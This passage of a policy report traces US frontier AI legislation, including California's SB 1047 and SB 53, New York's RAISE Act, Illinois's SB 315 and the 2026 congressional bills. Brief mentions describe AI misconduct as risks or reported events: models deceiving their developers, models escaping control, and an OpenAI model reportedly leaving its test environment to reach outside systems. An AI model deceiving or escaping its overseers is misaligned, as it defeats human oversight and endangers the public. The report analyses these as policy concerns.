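The bill still left open developers with more legal risk than closed ones. They had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not enable a critical harm, and their testing had to account for what other people might do to the model. The disagreement about open models depends on the evidence that a modified copy could help kill thousands of people. Those who believe it could will see the added legal risk as the point of the bill, because nobody can undo a release, while those who doubt it will see a deterrent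 to publishing models that researchers and small companies depend on.

Wiener defended SB 1047 as a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law what large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. That was true of the safety plans and testing, but much less true of its other requirements. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome, and that European legislators never considered requiring a shutdown capability or imposing duties on computing suppliers. OpenAI was among the companies that opposed the bill, Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

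### How SB 53 differed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading AI experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report described the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as "unclear but growing". It recommended that companies disclose how they manage such risks, report serious incidents and let employees raise concerns safely, but it did not endorse any bill.

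Legislators could support these recommendations without first settling the dispute about evidence. A legislator who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe had little reason to support a ban on risky releases, but might still want the state to require incident reports and published test results, which would help to show whether stricter rules were necessary. Wiener took up the recommendations in SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

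SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. By the time it releases each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk and any outside evaluation.

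Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Companies may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous way to report it.

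The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Wiener's SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty, the ban on risky releases, the duties on computing suppliers and the Board of Frontier Models. A July 2025 amendment restored a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030 under the version preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the legislature removed it before the final vote. The maximum fine fell to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it.

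Because a company writes its own framework, it largely decides what the law obliges it to do. It can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quoted Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough". The bill's supporters, in a letter reproduced in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), called the requirements "minimal" compared with what large companies already did voluntarily.

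SB 53 makes voluntary promises enforceable. Before the law, a company that ignored its safety policy risked only embarrassment, and a new competitor didn't need to have one. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the attorney general can sue a company that publishes a reassuring framework and ignores it.

SB 53 imposed far fewer duties than SB 1047 but received almost the same final support in the Senate. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a vote of 29 to 8, compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047 a year earlier. Senators had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May, before the Assembly added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, so the bill evidently lost some votes because of the new duties. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, still opposed it in September. The decisive change was that the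 governor was willing to sign.

### The RAISE Act before and after it was rewritten

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to the Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* called it primarily a transparency bill. It would require developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report incidents within 72 hours.

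The June text also included a version of SB 1047's ban, prohibiting a large developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that, the same maximums SB 1047 would have set for a model at its cost threshold.

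The bill also partly addressed Newsom's complaint about small models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and also cheaper ones made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output so that it gains similar abilities. CSIS thinks legislators had in mind the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose inexpensive R1 model had attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. A developer could still escape the law by making a small, capable model with some other method.

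Sources disagree about which version of the RAISE Act required third-party audits. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists them among the duties in the bill that passed, while CSIS places them in the bill's initial version. Both agree that the final law does not require them.

Hochul signed the Act in December 2025. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it in the next session, and Hochul used this practice to negotiate a very different law. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

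The amendments replaced the June text with one modelled on SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the requirements for frameworks and model reports and the definition of catastrophic risk are identical to California's. The amendments also removed the ban on risky releases and the rules on distilled models, and cut fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. Some legal guides still give the June figures. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists New York's casualty threshold as 100, but it is now 50.

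New York kept or added a few stricter terms, including the 72-hour deadline and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and charge large developers for its costs. But the final law has no whistleblower protection, which CSIS describes as effective and inexpensive, so cost to companies alone does not explain what the negotiators removed.

### The audit requirement in Illinois

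Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, built on the California and New York laws and added an annual audit. The Senate passed it on 21 May 2026 after four floor amendments, and the legislature completed passage on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that the House vote was unanimous and that only five senators, all Republicans, opposed the bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

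The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and its definition of catastrophic risk. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical incident. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing disclosure statements about their ownership and contacts. The framework and audit duties begin a year later. A company that skips its audit, misses a reporting deadline or violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

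The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the company, and its fee can't depend on the result. It can see unredacted documents, though the company may require it to read them on site. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

TechNet argued that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that this objection is weak because auditors have until 2028 to develop their methods and need only check whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether its model is safe.

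Even that will be hard to check if companies write vague frameworks. The center's example is a company that says it "may" seek outside advice, a commitment it cannot break. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the law, also conceded that a company could do everything in its framework, pass the audit and still release something risky.

SB 1047 also called for audits, but they would have been more demanding. Auditors would have checked compliance with every requirement, including the duty to take reasonable care and the ban on unreasonable risk, so they would have had to judge whether the precautions were adequate.

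| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final) | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and outcome | California, vetoed September 2024 | California, signed September 2025 | New York, signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Illinois, signed July 2026 |
| Threshold for main duties | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training compute | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
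| Casualties that define catastrophe | "Mass casualties", no number | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage that defines catastrophe | $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Ban on risky release | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
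| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, presented the bill as a response to current dangers. He said there had already been an AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack using AI on a water utility, and he alluded to Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model. Few incidents of this kind would meet the law's definition of catastrophe, and an audit of a safety framework might not have prevented them. But Didech could cite them in arguing for the bill, as sponsors of deepfake and chatbot bills could cite events from the start.

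OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. OpenAI's representative told senators that the company still preferred federal rules but thought matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction. Legislators estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market, and a developer is unlikely to build a different model for each. A company that already complies with SB 53 has little more to do under an almost identical law elsewhere, mainly the audit.

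Illinois also made it harder for a weaker federal standard to replace its audit requirement. All three laws let a company comply by meeting a designated federal standard instead. In Illinois that standard must include audits at least as strict as the state's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Congress could still preempt the law altogether.

### Bills that failed or shrank

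In Utah, a bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia would have required AI companies to publish plans for both frontier safety and child protection, but it had not passed when the session ended on 6 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). At the time, the White House was urging states to wait for federal rules.

If concern for children could get a frontier bill through a legislature, Fiefia's should have had a good chance. It called for plans from companies rather than restrictions on their products, and its sponsor belonged to the majority party. Its failure is evidence against the explanation based on identifiable victims, but only modest evidence, because none of the AI regulation bills in the article's account of Utah's session passed. Combining child-safety and frontier provisions may also have hurt the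 bill by giving opponents of either part a reason to stop both.

In Illinois, an earlier bill by Didech, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would similarly have covered both large chatbot providers and frontier developers. SB 315 leaves chatbots out, and it passed almost without opposition. Because the states differ in so many other ways, the comparison can't show that separating the subjects made the difference, but SB 315 does show that a frontier bill could pass without child-protection provisions.

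Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican sponsor of Texas's 2025 AI law, told Bloomberg Government that states disagree over whether to regulate "what AI could theoretically do" or things they definitely don't want it to do. He considered the second approach more effective. Newsom, a Democrat, drew a similar distinction in his veto message. Capriglione, however, was defending a law he had already narrowed.

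Connecticut's whistleblower protections place almost no burden on a company unless it has something to hide, and they fit easily into existing employment law. But they are much less useful without a published framework, because employees then have no public commitment to compare the company's conduct with.

Massachusetts and Michigan had not enacted their bills when CSIS completed its comparison in June 2026. Massachusetts's S. 2630 closely follows SB 53, with the same revenue threshold and no mandatory audit. Michigan's House Bill 4668 is stricter in most respects, although it lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It requires audits and covers models that cost as little as $5 million to train, provided the developer has spent $100 million on models in the past year. It therefore comes closer than any enacted law to covering the small but powerful models that worried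 Newsom.

### Whether heavier bills failed and lighter ones passed

CSIS concluded that heavier bills failed and modest ones passed. SB 1047 and SB 53 fit that pattern well, since they had the same author, legislature and governor, and the rewriting of the RAISE Act fits too. But the legislatures in both states passed the heavier versions by large margins, so the pattern mostly describes what two governors would sign. Both states have large technology or financial industries, and the governors may have worried more than legislators about driving companies away. Newsom mentioned in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

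Light duties were not enough to get bills passed in Massachusetts or Utah. If passage depends on how light a bill's duties are, a near copy of SB 53 should pass easily, unless legislators have not reached it yet or see little to gain from repeating California's law.

Illinois is the hardest case for CSIS's conclusion. Its law is stricter than California's and New York's, yet it met less resistance in the legislature than SB 53 did. Eight months before Illinois adopted an audit requirement that starts in 2028, California's legislators dropped a similarly modest one that would not have started until 2030. Calling the Illinois audit modest, as the NYU center does, therefore does little to reconcile the law with CSIS's conclusion.

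So something other than how demanding the duty was must have changed. The two largest independent developers supported the Illinois bill, and legislators could copy most of it from laws already in force or signed. The Mythos episode had also given them a recent example of a dangerous capability. All of this happened within a few months, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Opposition from trade associations alone was not enough to stop the bill, since TechNet, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association all fought the audit and lost.

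The evidence better supports a narrower version of CSIS's conclusion, that no state has enacted a rule letting it stop a company from releasing a frontier model because the model is too dangerous. SB 1047 contained a ban but was vetoed, New York removed its ban when it rewrote its bill, and the Illinois law leaves the decision to the developer even after an unfavorable audit. States have, however, enacted requirements for developers to publish information, file reports and submit to checks, including one requirement that industry groups fought.

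California's chatbot bills followed a similar course. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which might have kept minors from using chatbots, but signed the costly SB 1119, which left the products on sale. In California, at least, a bill's chances depended more on whether it might keep a product off the market than on whether it protected children or the unknown victims of a future disaster.

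## Frontier bills in Congress and the fight over state laws

Congress had enacted no frontier bill by early December 2026, more than three years after two senators proposed licensing advanced AI models. For much of that time, its members argued about whether states should be free to regulate AI at all. In 2025, concern for children helped the states win that argument, and their win also protected state frontier laws unrelated to children.

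### Federal proposals before 2026

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for a federal AI law. It would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. The text released by Blumenthal's office made licences conditional on testing models before release, managing their risks and reporting harmful incidents.

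The framework also called for bans on intimate deepfakes, AI-made child sexual abuse material and election interference. Congress has since made publishing intimate deepfakes a crime, in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but has not enacted a licensing system. Both ideas had bipartisan support at the start, so a difference in early bipartisan support can't explain why only one became law.

Four other senators proposed a narrower plan in 2024. It covered only the largest models and only extreme risks (biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear), according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Reed. They left open whether a new agency or a coordinating body would run the system.

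Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill based on part of their framework on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy before release. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the department would test whether a system could help make weapons or escape human control, and would use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules. Companies that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows no action after that.

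A month later the same two senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Bereaved parents supported it, but it hasn't passed either. Two bills are a small sample, and most bills fail, but both of these could have kept a product from its users, as could the bills Newsom vetoed.

### How child safety helped defeat the moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. More than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, objected that this moratorium would remove protections against harms as different as deepfake scams and algorithmic discrimination, according to StateScoop's *Congress — again — considers preempting state AI laws*.

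Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's lead sponsor, had reason to worry about the moratorium because she wanted more protection for children online and because Tennessee, her state, had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender in the Senate, offered her a five-year version that exempted child-safety and likeness laws, but only if they did not place an undue burden on AI systems. Almost any chatbot law burdens a chatbot company, so courts would have had to decide which laws qualified for the exemption.

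Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that Blackburn accepted the deal and abandoned it a day later. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once he had clearly lost, and supporters of preemption were trying again within five months. Blackburn's change of mind mattered most, because supporters needed her Republican vote to keep the moratorium.

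No state had a frontier law in force at the time, but New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act less than three weeks earlier, and California's was considering SB 53. The moratorium would probably have made both unenforceable. Blackburn was defending children and singers, but her opposition to the moratorium also helped the frontier bills.

In November 2025 Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. This time they considered adding child-safety bills. Alex Whitaker, who represents the states' chief information officers, told StateScoop that the aim was to placate members of both parties who feared that preemption would endanger children. His organisation still opposed the plan because states would lose the power to respond to new dangers. Thirty-six state attorneys general made a similar case in a letter that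 cited suicides and self-harm among chatbot users.

Groups concerned with catastrophic risk used the same argument. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which also works on nuclear weapons, called it "ghoulish" to promote preemption so soon after a House hearing on chatbot harms. He pointed to seven lawsuits by families against OpenAI. Congress passed the defence bill in December without preemption. The bill's AI provisions dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

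### The executive order and its exemption

President Trump then acted without Congress. His December 2025 order could not repeal state AI laws, so it set up the task force to challenge them and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI. This exemption is narrower than many summaries suggest. It limits what the advisers may propose to Congress, but does not stop the task force from suing over a chatbot law. Such a lawsuit would be awkward for an administration that had just promised to leave child safety to the states, which is probably why legislators considered the subject safe to legislate on.

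The White House published its legislative recommendations in March 2026. CSIS treats them, the order, and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan as parts of one strategy to win a technological race against China by removing rules that slow companies down. The recommendations needed a sponsor who could get them through both chambers, but the Republicans who might have done so disagreed about how much state law to override.

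### Whether the exemption steered states towards child safety

Brennen suggests that federal pressure encouraged states to concentrate on child safety in 2026. The timing fits, since fewer states passed AI laws that year even as chatbot laws spread, and Utah's frontier bill failed while the White House was urging states to wait.

But states were already passing child-safety laws before anyone offered them an exemption. By August 2025, 45 states had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited child sexual abuse material, according to a count by the advocacy group Enough Abuse, cited by StateScoop. California and New York passed their chatbot laws that year, while Congress was considering moratoriums that might have overridden them. The 2026 laws mostly copied those two and followed widely reported deaths and Senate testimony by parents.

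If the order was the main cause, chatbot laws should have been much more common in Republican states, because Republican legislators had more reason than Democrats to avoid offending Trump. Eight of the 23 states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers in 2026 passed chatbot laws, as did six of the 16 where Democrats had the same control.

- Republican states: 8 ÷ 23 = 35%
- Democratic states: 6 ÷ 16 = 38%

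The rates are almost the same, which suggests that most of these states would have acted anyway. The order may still have discouraged other kinds of AI law in Republican states, as it seems to have done in Utah. That effect is hard to measure for frontier bills because no Republican state had passed one before the order.

### What the government did after Mythos

Until the spring of 2026 the administration mostly dismissed warnings about dangerous AI. That changed after Anthropic restricted Mythos in April. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), officials began to talk about balancing innovation and safety, and some considered making developers obtain approval before release, as drug companies do. The order Trump signed around the start of June was milder. It set up a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test new models before release for their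 ability to carry out cyberattacks.

On 12 June the administration went much further, using export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw public access entirely.

After a year of attacking state AI rules as burdensome, the federal government took a frontier model off the market, which no state law allows a state to do. Bullock, who works on AI law and favours more regulation, objects that the government had to improvise with powers written for other purposes and that the company got no due process. He does not say whether the decision was right. Even someone who thinks the government overreacted has good reason to want a statute, because it could require evidence and allow an appeal.

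The White House has since tightened its control. Its AI task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. None of this needed a vote in Congress, and a later president could abandon it just as easily.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

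Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Mythos and wrote that its abilities had motivated her. In early June they released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

The House draft bill would require large developers to write and follow plans for managing risks, and to report critical incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI-testing body. CAISI would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. In return, the bill would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

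Bullock considered the federal half of the bargain the best proposal so far. Some of its transparency rules copied SB 53 almost word for word, but it would also have let federal officials write detailed regulations. SB 53 lets a company comply with a vague document, and he gives xAI's cursory safety framework as an example. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the most lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of lenient ones.

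He still opposed the draft because its preemption clause would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, a phrase that appears in no existing preemption law. Bullock thought most of the bill's critics would have accepted the exchange or stayed neutral if the clause covered only the three state frontier laws, but he expected courts to read it more broadly. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Industry and labour groups also objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

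Obernolte and Trahan responded with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and larger companies have more duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, with revenue and AI spending measured over the previous three years.

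| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass a yearly compliance audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Let a licensed outside body assess whether its precautions are adequate |

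The outside body would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. That is harder than the job of the auditors in Illinois, who check only whether a company has followed its own plan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Nobody can reliably calculate either the benefits or the risk, so an assessor who expects AI to cure diseases could approve a model that a more worried assessor would reject.

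The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. This approach is much closer to SB 1047 than to the laws that California and New York enacted, although it puts the burden on the government to show that a model is dangerous.

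On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that revived another part of SB 1047. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the draft's. It would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the official summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. It expressly preserves state laws protecting minors. The sponsors apparently learned from the moratorium, which was so broad that defenders of children, of musicians and of frontier laws united against it.

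This was close to the exchange that Bullock had said critics might accept, but some still refused. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the remaining preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists no later action. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, pressed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

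Supporters of preemption argue that differing state laws are expensive and confusing. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute article on Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier framework, argues that a federal law will help consumers and industry only if it replaces state laws. This argument is reasonable for chatbots, where states disagree about age checks, lawsuits and which products to cover. It is weaker for frontier models, because the three state laws are already so similar.

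### The plan to trade child safety for preemption

Obernolte and Trahan offered frontier rules in exchange for preemption, while the White House offered child-safety rules. In June 2026, White House officials met conservative family groups and, separately, companies that reportedly included Apple, Google, Meta and xAI. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the officials wanted a package that could pass both chambers but would not say which child-safety bills they supported.

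Their partner was Blackburn, who had done more than anyone to defeat the moratorium. Her package would have combined preemption with measures serving the interests she had defended in 2025, namely KOSA, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses. Her office promised that the deal would not include "blanket preemption" of AI or child-safety laws. No one in the negotiations defended frontier laws to a similar degree.

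*Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reports that Blackburn and Cruz met Trump on 20 July but left without his endorsement. The House had already passed its own child-safety package without KOSA's duty of care, and Obernolte was working on a different kind of preemption. The two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year.

Adding child safety to preemption therefore gave members more to disagree about. Supporters of KOSA might still oppose overriding state laws, and members who wanted preemption might dislike KOSA's duty of care.

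Child safety also competed with frontier bills for time. Cruz had planned a Commerce Committee session on AI before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The committee approved its four child-safety bills instead. Cruz put child safety first, but he does not appear to have been hostile to a frontier bill, since he was soon negotiating one.

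That negotiation included John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar. By mid-September they were considering a duty of care that would require AI developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also have overridden state laws. The participants disagreed about who should test the models, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill within a week. As of early December, they had not released a text.

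### The three bills of December 2026

Three frontier bills were under serious discussion in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Reps. Beyer (D), Jacobs (D) and Maloy (R) | Sen. Schiff (D) | Rep. Trahan (D) |
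| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside the company | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Control over release | Models must meet federal standards; Commerce can block them | Approval before each release | Commerce can block dangerous models; no binding safety standards |
| Stage | Discussion draft | Introduced 3 December | No committee vote |

The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the frontier bills. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before it released them, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grew and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research. They strongly support such rules but call the timetable the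 bill's biggest problem, because most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

It is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Celeste Maloy represents Utah, whose legislature let a much lighter frontier bill die in March. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said the outline leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. A frontier bill that preserves state power can evidently attract a Republican. But Trahan's decision to drop preemption has, at least for now, kept Obernolte from signing on, although the two are still talking.

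None of the three bills can realistically pass before this Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors are setting out positions for the next Congress, which Democrats will control. That makes ambitious proposals easier to publish, so a long list of strict provisions in December is weak evidence of what Congress will enact.

### Whether Mythos was the triggering event

Wilson thought new regulation usually needs a crisis, and frontier bills had lacked one until 2026. Mythos may have been that crisis. Before it, Congress had a few frameworks and a testing bill that never left committee. Within eight months, members had produced several detailed frontier bills, and the Senate majority leader was negotiating another.

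The best evidence that Mythos changed minds comes from the administration, which had opposed this kind of regulation and gained nothing obvious by reversing itself. Trahan's shift is weaker evidence because she already wanted more oversight of AI, and Mythos only led her to accept preemption. But according to Bullock, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run most of the proposed systems, had shown no public sign by July of taking the risks more seriously.

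Mythos was also only the first of several shocks. In July an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and reached outside systems. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape that week when she and her colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. A bill to make CAISI monitor self-improving AI responds to that request, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* reports that OpenAI urged congressional offices on 9 September to pass safety legislation. Because these events came so close together, it is impossible to say what effect Mythos would have had alone.

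The lack of a statute after eight months is only weak evidence against it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took about a year and a half from the incidents at Mani's and Berry's schools to the president's signature, and it faced far less opposition. KOSA's supporters have been waiting much longer for a law.

Mythos differs from the crises in Wilson's examples and from the deaths behind the chatbot bills because Anthropic restricted the model before it caused a known disaster. Alarm over what the model could do moved officials who receive security briefings and can act on their own authority, but it has not yet led 60 senators to agree on who should test the models and whether states may add their own rules. By restricting models itself, the administration has also made legislation somewhat less urgent, since a member of Congress who is worried about the next Mythos can tell voters that the government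 already has the power to stop it.

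## Records of lobbying and campaign spending

Trade groups opposed costly duties on AI developers in both chatbot and frontier bills, but the developers were divided. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's vetoed frontier bill, in 2024. In 2026 it supported California's SB 1119 on chatbots and Illinois's SB 315 on frontier models, both of which require independent audits. By then the industry was treating the two kinds of bill much the same, so its opposition alone can't explain why frontier laws are rarer.

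### Who supported and who opposed each measure

Companies reveal their positions in letters, committee testimony and lobbying disclosures, in which lobbyists must name their clients and report what the clients paid. The table combines these sources with press reports. It uses SB 1119 to represent the chatbot bills because establishing each company's position on the two 2025 bills, SB 243 and AB 1064, would require going through California's filings. A dash means the company's position is not established, which is different from neutrality.

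| Measure | AI developers | Social media platforms | Investors | Trade groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | – | Several of the largest in favour | – | – |
| SB 1119 (chatbots) | OpenAI in favour | – | – | California Chamber of Commerce opposed unless amended; TechNet and American Innovators Network critical |
| SB 1047 | OpenAI opposed; Anthropic tentatively in favour after amendments | – | – | AI Alliance opposed |
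| SB 53 | Anthropic in favour | Meta funded campaigns against AI rules it considered burdensome | – | California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed |
| RAISE Act | – | Meta lobbied on it | Andreessen Horowitz funded opponents; Ron Conway opposed | NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and American Innovators Network opposed; Tech:NYC wanted it closer to SB 53 |
| SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | – | – | TechNet objected to audits; NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed |

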